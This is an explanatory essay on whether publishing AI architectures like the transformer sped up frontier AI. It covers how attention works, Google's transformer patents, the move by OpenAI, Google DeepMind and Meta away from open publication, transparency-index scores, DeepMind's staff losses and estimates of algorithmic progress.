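# Publishing Foundational AI Architectures: Norms, Effects and the Case for Withholding

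## What is made public when an AI architecture is published?

In June 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, published the design of the transformer, a new kind of neural network. Nearly all leading AI systems now use a version of it, including those of Google's competitors, who learned of it from the paper. Researchers and policy specialists have since argued over whether such openness sped up the development of the most capable AI, and whether a laboratory that finds a comparable design today should keep it private. Both questions depend on what a laboratory reveals when it publishes a design rather than a finished system.

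A neural network is a program that turns one set of numbers into another through many layers of simple arithmetic. To handle text, it cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a list of numbers, called a vector. The architecture is the network's design, set before training, which specifies the computations it performs and how they connect. Training then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until the output is good. Even a cleverly designed network produces noise until it is trained, and two networks with the same architecture can do quite different jobs if their weights differ. The training recipe is everything else a developer needs to train a model well, such as the data, the settings and the order of the stages. Compute is the arithmetic itself, or the hardware that performs it.

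### From recurrence to attention

Before 2017 most language systems used recurrent networks, the best-known type being the LSTM ("long short-term memory"). A recurrent network processes a sentence one token at a time and updates an internal state after each token. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes the usual layout for translation, with one recurrent network to process the source sentence and another to produce the translation.

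This had two drawbacks. The first versions had to fit the whole sentence into the internal state, and according to slides from a 2017 Google talk at IWSLT, a workshop on spoken-language translation, they broke down on long sentences. Researchers fixed this in 2014 by adding attention, which gave the second network access to all the internal states of the first. The second drawback was speed, because a recurrent network cannot start on the fiftieth token until it has finished the forty-ninth, while the chips that train neural networks work best when doing thousands of calculations at once.

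*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer, which kept the attention mechanism of earlier networks but removed their recurrence. Uszkoreit (2017), a co-author, explained the change on Google's research blog with the sentence "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". A recurrent network has to process every word between "bank" and "river" before it can determine which kind of bank is meant. A transformer compares the two words directly, in one step.

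The comparison follows a single formula:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

For each token, the network computes three vectors called the query, key and value. The query is used to search the other tokens, the key is what queries are matched against, and the value holds the content the token passes on. Q, K and V stack these vectors for the whole text, with one row per token. Kᵀ is K with its rows and columns swapped, so QKᵀ is a grid containing the dot product of every query with every key (the sum of the products of their matching entries). dₖ is the number of entries in a key. Softmax raises the constant e to the power of each score in a row and divides the results by their total, which gives positive weights that add up to one. Multiplying by V then gives each token a weighted average of all the values.

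In this example, the input is the three words "the river bank", and the query for "bank" is (1, 2, 0, 1). Each key has four entries, so √dₖ is 2. The first entry of each value stands for "water" and the second for "money".

| Word | Key | Dot product with the query | Divided by 2 | Share after softmax | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 0) |
| river | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (4, 0) |
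| bank | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (2, 2) |

The weighted average comes to about (3.2, 0.5). The value for "bank" was evenly split between water and money, but the new vector for "bank" leans heavily towards water. In a real network, training sets all these numbers, and single entries rarely have such clear meanings.

Dividing by √dₖ is the kind of small detail that can decide whether a design trains at all. If the entries of queries and keys vary independently with variance 1, their dot product has variance dₖ, so long vectors give very large scores. Softmax then puts almost all the attention on one token, which leaves training with little signal about how to adjust the model's weights. Vaswani and colleagues suspected this was why unscaled versions did badly, and rescaled the scores to prevent it. They also ran several attention calculations in parallel, eight "heads" in the standard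 model, each with its own queries, keys and values. Because a weighted average ignores word order, they added sine and cosine values to each token's vector to mark its position.

The network can calculate the result for "bank" without first having the result for "river". During training, the whole text is known in advance, so a chip can process all positions together, with a mask that stops the network from using words it is supposed to predict. The network still writes new text one token at a time. Because attention compares every token with every other, the work in an attention layer grows with n² × d for n tokens and vectors of length d, against n × d² for a recurrent layer. Attention therefore takes less work when the text has fewer tokens than the vectors have entries. The standard model's vectors have 512 entries, so this is true for nearly any sentence.

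### What a laboratory can disclose

A laboratory can publish more or less about an architecture. The table lists what it can release, ordered from the least disclosure to the item that gives an outsider a working model.

| Disclosure | What an outsider can do with it | What the outsider still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The idea ("drop recurrence, keep attention") | Search in the right direction | The details, and evidence that the idea works |
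| The paper with its experiments | Judge whether the method is worth the money, rebuild it from the description, skip variants that failed | Tricks the paper leaves out; time for debugging |
| The code | Run and modify the same design at once, and settle whatever the paper leaves ambiguous | Settings that suit a large training run |
| The training recipe, apart from the data | Repeat the procedure on other data | Data of the same quality |
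| The data | Reproduce the model closely and study what it learned from | Compute for the training run |
| The weights | Run the model, and adapt it with a little further training | The means to build a better successor, unless the recipe and data come too |

Firms can skip steps in this order. Many release weights but say nothing about their data. But a firm cannot easily release weights and hide the architecture, because nobody can run the weights without knowing which computations use them.

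Vaswani and colleagues disclosed nearly everything on the list. They gave the dimensions of two models, one with 65 million weights and one with 213 million. They named the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the weights during training), described how the size of its adjustments rose and then fell over the run, and listed the techniques that kept the network from memorising its examples. The training data, about 4.5 million English-German sentence pairs and 36 million English-French ones, were already public from a standard translation contest, and the paper linked to the code. In his post, Uszkoreit invited readers to download the library and train their own transformers with "just a few commands".

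"Attention Is All You Need" also reported the model's results. On BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a machine translation matches human ones, the larger model reached 28.4 from English to German, more than two points above the best earlier system. From English to French it reached 41.8 (41.1 in the conference version by Vaswani and colleagues). The paper also included trials that changed one part of the design at a time, which were perhaps as useful to a competitor. A single attention head scored 0.9 points below the best setting, and too many heads also lowered the score. Shorter keys made the model worse. Learned position markers did about as well as the sine and cosine pattern, so other groups didn't need to repeat that comparison.

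"Attention Is All You Need" was published in 2017 without trained weights, but this hardly mattered because a university group could produce equivalent weights in a week. The larger model took three and a half days to train on one machine with eight graphics chips, or 28 chip-days, and the smaller one took twelve hours. Training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at a given date, is now very expensive even with a full description, and the leading laboratories no longer publish one.

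### The patent

Google also sought to patent the design, filing a first provisional application on 23 May 2017, twenty days before the date on the paper. In many countries, an inventor who publishes first can no longer get a patent. The United States granted the patent by Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues (2020), *Attention-Based Sequence Transduction Neural Networks*, which lists the paper's eight authors as inventors and continues an earlier patent in the same family. Canada's patent office granted Polosukhin and Vaswani (2023) in October 2023. Google received another US patent under the same title as the 2020 one in February 2025, according to Trea's *Ashish Teku Vaswani*, a page in a patent database.

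A patent applicant has to describe the invention publicly, and in return gets the right to sue anyone who uses it without permission.

Courts would have to decide how much of modern AI these patents cover. The 2017 design had an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder that writes the translation, while GPT-type language models use only a decoder. The first claim of the 2020 patent describes a decoder with self-attention and does not list an encoder network among its parts, although it does require the decoder to receive a representation of an input sequence. One forum poster, in *How unusual is the fact that there is no AI monopoly*, understood the patent to cover only designs with both an encoder and a decoder, which would exclude GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, but that reading looks too narrow. Google has since obtained a separate patent on the decoder-only design itself,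 *Attention-based decoder-only sequence transduction neural networks* (Shazeer, Kaiser and colleagues, 2024).

Google does not appear to have sued anyone over the transformer. The press has reported no such suit, though a private licence or a warning letter might leave no public trace. Google does value AI patents, and its general counsel, Halimah DeLaine Prado, described a "decadelong emphasis on patenting our AI developments" in ABA Journal's *Proposed patent reforms will harm AI innovation, Google GC says*. Suits in this field have been rare so far. In Bloomberg Government's *The AI Patent Litigation War Hasn’t Started* (2026), the patent lawyer Alexis Cohen counted 53 US district court cases filed in 2025 over the class of patents that includes neural networks. The patent office granted more than 32,000 patents in that class the same year, and Cohen expects many more suits. A Texas company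 has already sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, over patents the company holds on attention, according to Law360's *Anthropic Accused Of Infringing AI Attention Patents*. In practice, then, the transformer has been free to use, but Google has kept a legal claim on it that it could still try to enforce.

### Ideas and weights

Much of the public debate over openness in AI is about releasing model weights. Publishing an idea works differently, and arguments about one often don't hold for the other.

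Neither publishing an architecture nor releasing a model's weights can be undone, because others keep copies. But a downloaded model's abilities stay roughly fixed unless someone modifies it, and newer models overtake it. Developers use a published architecture to build those newer models, and also apply it in fields where its discoverers have not tested it. "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the transformer, reported experiments on translation and on the grammatical analysis of English sentences, and mentioned images, audio and video only as plans. A developer can test a model before deciding whether to release its weights, but when the paper appeared in June 2017, there was no large language model built on the transformer to test.

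An idea is also useless without compute. Someone who downloads weights needs only enough hardware to run the model, because another party has already paid for the training run. An architecture paper offers a better way to spend a training budget, but the reader has to have that budget. This requirement slows misuse by individuals and small groups but does little to slow a rival laboratory.

Published weights most help people who could never have trained the model themselves, whereas a published method tends to favour developers with more compute. Suppose that a new architecture halves the compute needed for a given performance, and that one developer has 100 units of compute and another has 1. After publication they can do what used to take 200 units and 2. The ratio between them is unchanged, but the large developer has gained the equivalent of 100 units and the small one has gained the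 equivalent of 1. If profit or danger depends on the most capable system, nearly all of the effect of publishing comes through the few organisations that already have the most hardware. The small developer still benefits, because it can now do tasks that used to need 2 units.

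## How did open publication become the norm in AI, and how far has it been abandoned?

Google was following a custom when it published the transformer in 2017. Machine-learning researchers had been making their papers free to read for more than fifteen years, and the companies that hired them had agreed to let them keep publishing. Since 2023, the leading US laboratories have largely stopped publishing the work behind their best models, mostly for commercial reasons, although they still publish much of their other research.

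### How papers became free

In 2001, forty editors of the journal *Machine Learning* resigned over what its publisher charged for access. They backed the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, which was free to read online. Researchers also began posting preprints, papers not yet peer reviewed, on arXiv, a free server that the physicist Paul Ginsparg had started in 1991. The field's main conferences, which matter more to a researcher's career than most journals, put their proceedings online for free. The International Conference on Learning Representations, which Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio started in 2013, also posts the referees' reports. A new method could now reach every competitor within days of being written up. "Attention Is All You Need" went online in June 2017, six months before its conference presentation.

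Researchers defended these habits in 2018, when the publisher of *Nature* was preparing to launch *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a journal that would charge for access. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, organised a public pledge not to submit papers to the journal, review for it or edit it. More than 3,000 people signed, including employees of Google and Facebook. The journal appeared anyway in January 2019.

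The signatories had agreed only to oppose charging people for access to finished papers. They had not promised to write up everything they discovered, and an employer could tell its staff to keep a result to themselves without breaking the pledge.

Employers decided whether a discovery was published, and those employers were increasingly companies. Universities and industry did roughly equal amounts of AI research until the early 2000s, according to Eastwood, a writer for the business school MIT Sloan, but industry then pulled ahead because it had more computing power and data. According to Albergotti (2024) in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation*, technology firms spent a decade luring academics with both higher pay and a promise that they could go on publishing their breakthroughs.

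Apple kept its AI researchers from publishing until December 2016, when its new head of AI research, Ruslan Salakhutdinov, told a conference audience that they now could. Observers had long blamed the secrecy for Apple's trouble in hiring academics. Letting staff publish was therefore partly a way for companies to recruit, and it made sense for as long as they needed academics more than they feared imitators.

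### OpenAI's promise

When OpenAI's founders announced it as a non-profit in December 2015, they said they would "freely collaborate" with others and aimed to "build value for everyone rather than shareholders" (both quoted in Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, The Verge, 2023). They also said they would strongly encourage researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe’* (Kahn, 2023) reports that Elon Musk, one of the founders, has said he chose the name OpenAI because he wanted a laboratory that published all its research.

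At least one other founder saw the promise as temporary. In January 2016, about three weeks after the launch, Ilya Sutskever wrote in an email to Musk and others that the "Open" meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI released the exchange in March 2024, during a legal dispute with Musk. It had given the public a milder warning in its April 2018 charter, which said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing.

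For several years, though, OpenAI remained fairly open about its methods. It delayed the release of the full GPT-2 model in 2019 but published the design. Its GPT-3 paper of May 2020 gave the model's size (175 billion weights in 96 layers), the sources of its training text and the main training settings. OpenAI kept the weights private and sold access to the model, but a rival could use the published details to build something close to it. Meta did so in 2022 with its OPT model, which had the same number of weights.

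### The closing

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 caught Google off guard. In February 2023 Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, told researchers at an internal meeting that they would have to hold back their papers. The Washington Post reported the change that May, citing people familiar with the meeting. Google had published several hundred AI studies since 2019. It would now release AI research only after it had had the chance to use the findings in its own products, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, which summarised the Post's report. Part of the motive was a concern that Google's own papers had helped OpenAI to build ChatGPT.

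OpenAI went further on 14 March 2023, when it launched GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the model as "Transformer-style" and states that OpenAI trained it to predict the next token, using public and licensed data, then adjusted it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that rewards answers people prefer. The report gives no further details about the architecture, model size, hardware, compute, dataset construction or training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4" as its reasons. It also said it would share further details with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

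One result in the report shows how selective disclosure can work. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text, soon after the training run began. It fitted this equation to much smaller models trained in the same way:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

L is the loss, C is the compute, and a, b and c are constants chosen to fit the results of the small models. The constant b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows, and c is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. None of the small models used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, yet the prediction was highly accurate. This is useful to a competitor because it means cheap experiments can show whether an expensive run is worth the money. But OpenAI plotted compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers could see that the method worked without learning how large the run had been.

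Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, said in interviews that spring that OpenAI was withholding GPT-4's design more because of competition than safety. He told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected this to change. Kahn reported in Fortune that the primary reason was that "it is simply a competitive environment", and that OpenAI did not want rivals to copy its achievement quickly. In April a questioner at Stanford asked whether safety or the need for money had driven the decision. Sutskever answered that current models were not capable enough for safety to be the main reason and that the field was "in the competitive phase", according to the transcript in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023).

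The Verge also asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research. "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong," Sutskever replied. If AI was going to become extremely powerful, he argued, "it just does not make sense to open-source". But the question was about research, and open-sourcing usually means releasing a model. OpenAI had already kept GPT-3's weights private in 2020. With GPT-4, it also stopped disclosing the design and training. The risk of giving people a powerful model does not by itself explain why OpenAI would not say how many weights GPT-4 had.

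OpenAI may also have had a legal motive. Artists and the photo agency Getty Images were already suing makers of image generators over their training data, and some observers thought OpenAI wanted to avoid similar claims. When Vincent raised this, Sutskever said that training data "is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters. He did not reply when asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material in the data.

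Other companies were making similar choices. Albergotti reported that by February 2024 leading AI firms were asking employees to keep their achievements secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing altogether. Google had revealed little about how Gemini, its main family of models, worked. Anthropic published its safety research but withheld findings on capabilities for competitive reasons. Albergotti asked the chief executive of one major AI company whether it would publish its discoveries, and "the CEO looked at me like I was crazy". Meta was the exception at the time. It published its research and let almost anyone download its models.

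The next tightening to become public was at Google DeepMind, which Google had formed in April 2023 by merging its Google Brain team with DeepMind, the London laboratory it bought in 2014. On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former research scientists, reported that DeepMind had set a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. It had also made its vetting tougher, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published. "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," one current researcher told the newspaper. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) carries an extract of the article.

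A six-month embargo would have had little effect on the transformer paper, moving its publication from June to December 2017, the month of the conference. The researcher evidently expected DeepMind to refuse to publish such a paper today, which would be stricter than the written rule. This is one person's impression, but three former researchers similarly said that DeepMind was most reluctant to share innovations a competitor could exploit.

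The same former researchers mentioned another category, papers that made Gemini look worse than rival models. DeepMind also held back work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Such papers reveal no trade secrets, so a company that suppresses them is protecting its reputation or avoiding a quarrel. They are also the research that customers and safety researchers would most like to read.

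DeepMind said that it remained committed to publishing, and some of the alarm in 2025 went beyond what the Financial Times had described. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) reports that Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, head of the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, found it hard to imagine DeepMind releasing a project like AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. But AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and the reported embargo concerned strategic papers on generative AI, so DeepMind could restrict its language model research and still publish its work in biology.

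### Who publishes what in late 2026

The leading US laboratories still release long documents with each new model, but these mostly report test scores and safety evaluations, and the labs' methods have become harder to learn about. In January 2026 Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* described companies keeping private research they might once have shared, which slowed the exchange of ideas. By October the concern about trade secrets extended to what outsiders published. Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what independent evaluators of their models could publish, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026).

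These laboratories still publish some architecture research. At the end of 2024 researchers at Google Research, a division separate from DeepMind, published Titans, a design with a memory that keeps learning while the model is in use. In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights and architecture of two models called gpt-oss. But outsiders rarely get the design and training recipe of a current flagship model. Daniel Zhang of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI told Albergotti in 2024 that big companies still published many papers, but that the papers were less likely to explain how the most advanced models worked. The number of corporate papers could therefore stay level, or even rise, while the information most useful to a rival disappeared.

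Meta has also become less open. In July 2024 it described its Llama 3 models in a paper of more than ninety pages, which covered the architecture and training stages and included a log of hardware failures. It released Llama 4 in April 2025 with a blog post and a short model card. That July its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

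Chinese laboratories now provide the most detailed accounts of large models. DeepSeek's December 2024 report on its V3 model covers the architecture, optimizer settings, hardware arrangement and number of chip-hours. V3 uses a form of attention that DeepSeek had published earlier that year, which saves memory during text generation by storing keys and values in compressed form. Moonshot, another Chinese company, adopted this form of attention and followed DeepSeek's general design for its Kimi K2 model. Its report, published in July 2025, included a new technique for stopping attention scores from growing so large that they disrupt training. Moonshot had built on a direct competitor's work, much as OpenAI once built on Google's paper, but unlike OpenAI it published its improvements.

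The table compares what developers disclosed about four large models.

| Model | Number of weights | Training text | Compute | Can outsiders download the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens, with the share from each source | About 3 × 10²³ operations | No |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | Withheld | Public and licensed data, amount withheld | Withheld | No |
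| Llama 3.1 (Meta, 2024) | 405 billion | About 15 trillion tokens, with a rough mix of subjects | 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, 2024) | 671 billion, of which 37 billion are active for each token | 14.8 trillion tokens, with few details of sources | 2.8 million chip-hours | Yes |

Meta and DeepSeek did not release their training data, but some non-profit groups release theirs. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle publishes the data, code, recipe and weights of its OLMo models, along with copies saved at intervals during training, but these models are much smaller than the frontier ones. Universities are also open, but few can afford to test an idea at large scale. Zhang said that even researchers at Stanford often complained of having too little compute for a doctoral thesis.

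New AI companies differ in how open they are. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without publishing a description of its methods. LeCun left Meta and launched AMI Labs in January 2026 to build world models, systems that learn how the physical world behaves. AMI presents itself as an alternative to increasingly closed laboratories, according to Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong*, and LeCun considers open source essential to progress. Openness may be hard to sustain among world model companies, though. In September 2026 TechCrunch ran a story headlined *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets*, a headline repeated by ClawBeat (2026).

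### Measuring the trend

Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the best-known attempt to measure disclosure. They give each company a point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses about its main model, from the sources of its data to its policy on whistleblowers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported the third round.

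| Year | Companies | Average score | Top score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Material already public |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports the companies wrote for the index |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Company reports for seven, the researchers' own search for six |

The averages are not enough to show that companies opened up in 2024 and closed again in 2025. Much of the rise in 2024 came from the change in procedure, because companies used their reports to disclose things they had never published. In 2025 the researchers replaced many of the 100 questions and assessed Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, which may explain some of the fall.

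Comparisons between companies that faced the same questions are safer. Six companies appear in all three rounds. Among them, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023, but last and second to last in 2025. Meta lost 29 points between 2024 and 2025 and OpenAI lost 14, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between two and six. The new questions alone can't easily explain why Meta fell so much further, since all five companies faced them. Wan and colleagues also found that some companies had stopped disclosing certain information. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gave its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its total score rose from 25 to 66 over the three rounds.

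However, the index is a poor guide to whether developers publish their ideas. Only about five of its 100 questions in 2025 concern design and training method: the model's basic properties, a detailed description of its architecture, the training stages, the objectives at each stage, and the code. Twenty are about data, and 36 are about what happens to the model after release. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30 points, below the overall mean, although DeepSeek had told competitors more about how to build a large model than any leading US laboratory had. IBM, which is not a frontier developer, scored 95, the highest in the history of the index. DeepSeek's technical reports are better evidence than its score about whether another architecture as important as the transformer would become public.

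### DeepMind's staff losses

If companies once let researchers publish in order to recruit them, tighter rules should make recruitment harder. Data published in August 2026 seemed to confirm this. Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks technical workers, used public information to follow 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported the results in Fortune. DeepMind hired about twelve such people for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. In 2022–23 it accounted for 49% of such hires across Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but three years later for only 18.6%.

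Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, said the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, and Zeki's researchers suggested the rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions. A former engineer said that anyone who joined before 2023 "thought they were joining an AI research lab" and then had to build products for Google.

The ratio of hires to departures is hard to interpret because it depends on a company's growth as well as on how many people want to leave. Suppose that one in ten employees leaves each year. A laboratory of 100 people that grows by 27% a year, DeepMind's average since 2022, must hire 37 people, ten to replace those who leave and 27 to grow. Its ratio is 3.7 to 1. Anthropic has grown by about 152% a year, so with the same rate of departures it would hire 162 people for every ten who left, a ratio of about 16 to 1. Zeki's actual figure for Anthropic in 2025 was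 22 to 1, so most of Anthropic's apparent lead could come from its growth. DeepMind's starting ratio may also be inflated, because the merger with Google Brain took place in that quarter, the second of 2023, and Zeki may have counted some of Brain's staff as new arrivals.

The fall from twelve to two is still large, and well-known researchers have left, including thirteen of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 named authors. But the timing is weak evidence about the cause. Google tightened its rules in early 2023 and DeepMind's embargo became public in 2025, and two counts taken more than three years apart cannot show whether departures rose after either change. Much else happened in those years. Current and former employees told Nolan about cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, shares in OpenAI and Anthropic that might rise sharply when those companies went public, and frustration with Google's position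 in the AI race. Fortune (2026) had reported other grievances earlier that month, including missed deadlines for Gemini 3.5 Pro and a public dispute between DeepMind and its staff over defence contracts.

Where people went after leaving DeepMind suggests that the publication rules were not the main reason they left. Of those who left in the previous twelve months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Someone leaving because of an embargo on language-model papers would be unlikely to choose Anthropic, which withholds its capability research, or OpenAI, which would not reveal the size of GPT-4. Dean, who had announced the 2023 restrictions, was among those who left Google in August 2026, in his case to launch a start-up.

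Hurd's suggestion does fit one detail, the specialties of the people who left DeepMind. The embargo applied to generative AI, and specialists in language models and in systems that combine text with images or sound made up 19.2% of those who left but only 15.6% of those who joined. This is a loss of share rather than the net loss Nolan called it, because with two people joining for every one who left, about 31 such specialists would have arrived for every 19 who departed. Rivals also bid hardest for these specialists, so they would be likely to leave whatever the publication rules were.

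A better test would compare departures before and after the embargo took effect among DeepMind researchers whose papers it covered and among those whose papers it did not, adjusting for the outside offers each group received. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the publication rules drove away a fair number of researchers or almost none. The data do show that DeepMind could tighten its rules and still hire more researchers than it lost. The need to recruit academics helped open up corporate AI research in the 2010s, but by 2026 that need was too weak to keep the research open.

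## How much did the transformer improve on what came before?

Publishing the transformer could not have mattered much if it had been only slightly better than the recurrent networks it replaced. Researchers measure such improvements by compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better method reduces the compute needed to reach a given performance. Their estimates for the transformer vary from about 7 to several hundred, partly because the gain seems to grow with the size of the training run.

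Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore define the gain as a function, f(C), instead of a single number. Suppose a developer trains a model with an old method, A, using C operations. A new method, B, has a gain of f(C) over A if it matches that model's performance using only

C / f(C)

operations. If an LSTM needs 10¹⁸ operations to reach some level and a transformer needs 10¹⁷, the gain at that point is 10. At a larger budget it might be 50.

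### The experiments

Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component of a system to measure how much it contributes. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million weights and swapped its parts, one at a time, for older alternatives. A newer way of marking word order made training 1.44 times as efficient as the sine and cosine pattern of 2017. A newer activation function, the simple operation a network applies to numbers between its larger calculations, improved efficiency by a factor of 1.17. AdamW, now a standard optimizer, improved it by a factor of 1.67 over an older one. Changes to the schedule for the size of training adjustments improved it by a factor of less than 1.05.

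These gains also overlapped. Four changes separated the modern transformer from a version close to the 2017 design. Multiplying their individual gains gives a combined factor of 3.55, but Gundlach and colleagues measured a factor of 1.33 when they reverted all four at once. They suggest that an old part may fit badly into a newer system, so swapping it in alone exaggerates the newer part's contribution.

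They then compared transformers and LSTMs of various sizes, all trained on the same collection of web text. The transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million weights, and the LSTMs had up to about 20 million. The LSTMs followed a strong recipe from 2017 and had one recurrent layer, because a second layer made the results worse at every size.

To reach a loss of 5.3, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. To reach 4.4, a better result, it needed 29 times less. Gundlach and colleagues fitted each network's results with an equation of the same form as the one OpenAI used to predict GPT-4's loss:

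L = 1.9 + A / C^α

The 1.9 is the part of the loss that more compute cannot remove. A and α are constants for each design, and α sets how quickly the rest shrinks as compute grows.

| Network | A | α | Cut in removable loss from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 | 14.3% |
| Early transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 | 18.5% |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 | 19.3% |

The small difference between the percentages compounds. According to these curves, an early transformer trained with 2 × 10¹⁸ operations would reach a loss of about 3.66. An LSTM would need about 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations, nearly 80 times as many, to match it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the gain was about 77-fold for typical compute budgets in 2017.

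For 2023 compute budgets, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that moving from LSTMs to early transformers improved efficiency 352-fold, within a total of 3,360-fold for all the improvements they considered. The remaining factor of about 9.5 combines the small changes from the ablations, a gain of up to 2-fold from "mixture of experts" designs (which use only part of the network for each token), and a correction to how developers divided compute between network size and training text. OpenAI researchers had advised in 2020 that most of a larger budget should go into a bigger network, but DeepMind's Chinchilla study showed in 2022 that developers should increase the amount of training text just as fast. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, this correction reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 3.4 for a run of 10²² operations and 7 for a run of 10²³.

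The figures of 77 and 352 measure the extra compute an LSTM would need to match a transformer trained on a given budget. The definition of f(C) starts from the old method's budget instead, which gives a smaller number. By the same curves, a transformer could match an LSTM trained with 2 × 10¹⁸ operations using roughly a twenty-fifth of the compute.

### Why the gain favours large developers

A larger model trained on more text may make better use of the transformer's direct access to earlier words. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Gundlach and colleagues trained on passages of only 128 tokens, which leave little distant text to use. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) had already classed the transformer as an advance that depends on compute, on the grounds that the benefits of attention do not justify its overhead in small models. It put the gain at 50 or more.

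When developers all adopt a new method, the relative gap between them widens if the method's gain increases with compute and stays the same if the gain is constant. If the fitted curves hold, a developer with 100 times as much compute as another would see its lead grow from 100 times to about 450 times when both switch from LSTMs to early transformers, measured by the compute LSTMs would need for the same results.

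*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version of this in a simple model:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms don't help until the developer buys more compute. In reality the smaller developer would still gain something, as it did in the example above.

Growth in compute can also look like a stream of new discoveries. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* illustrates this with figures from the first version of the study by Gundlach and colleagues, which gave a total gain of 21,400 between 2017 and 2025. With budgets held at 10¹⁸ operations, the total would have been only 155. Both totals count the same inventions, but most of the gain appeared only because developers kept buying more hardware.

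### The estimate of 22,000

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated a much larger total gain using a different method. Ho and colleagues collected published results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a statistical model in which algorithms improve at a steady exponential rate. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8.4 months, and extrapolated, "naively" in their word, to a gain of around 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues quote this figure for 2012 to 2023, but Ho and colleagues calculated it from 2014.

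The 95% confidence interval for the halving time ran from 4.5 to 14.3 months, which over nine years gives a total improvement of between about 190-fold and 17-million-fold. Gundlach and colleagues' total of 3,360-fold falls well inside that range, so the two totals do not contradict each other.

The studies differ more over what caused the gains. In their preferred model, Ho and colleagues assume that a year's progress saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. But later language models in their data also tended to be larger, so a few inventions whose value grew with scale could produce much the same trend as a steady supply of new ones. Ho and colleagues warned about this, and noted that they had not observed even a 10,000-fold gain in their data.

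Their total also includes better training data, which their method cannot separate from better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same text, so their estimate excludes improvements in data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Patel and Han combined model designs and text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, they found a 12.0-fold gain from newer data and a 3.7-fold gain from newer designs and training methods. A 12-fold gain would more than account for the 6.5-fold difference between 3,360 and 22,000, although Patel and Han studied different years and scored their models on benchmark questions instead of loss.

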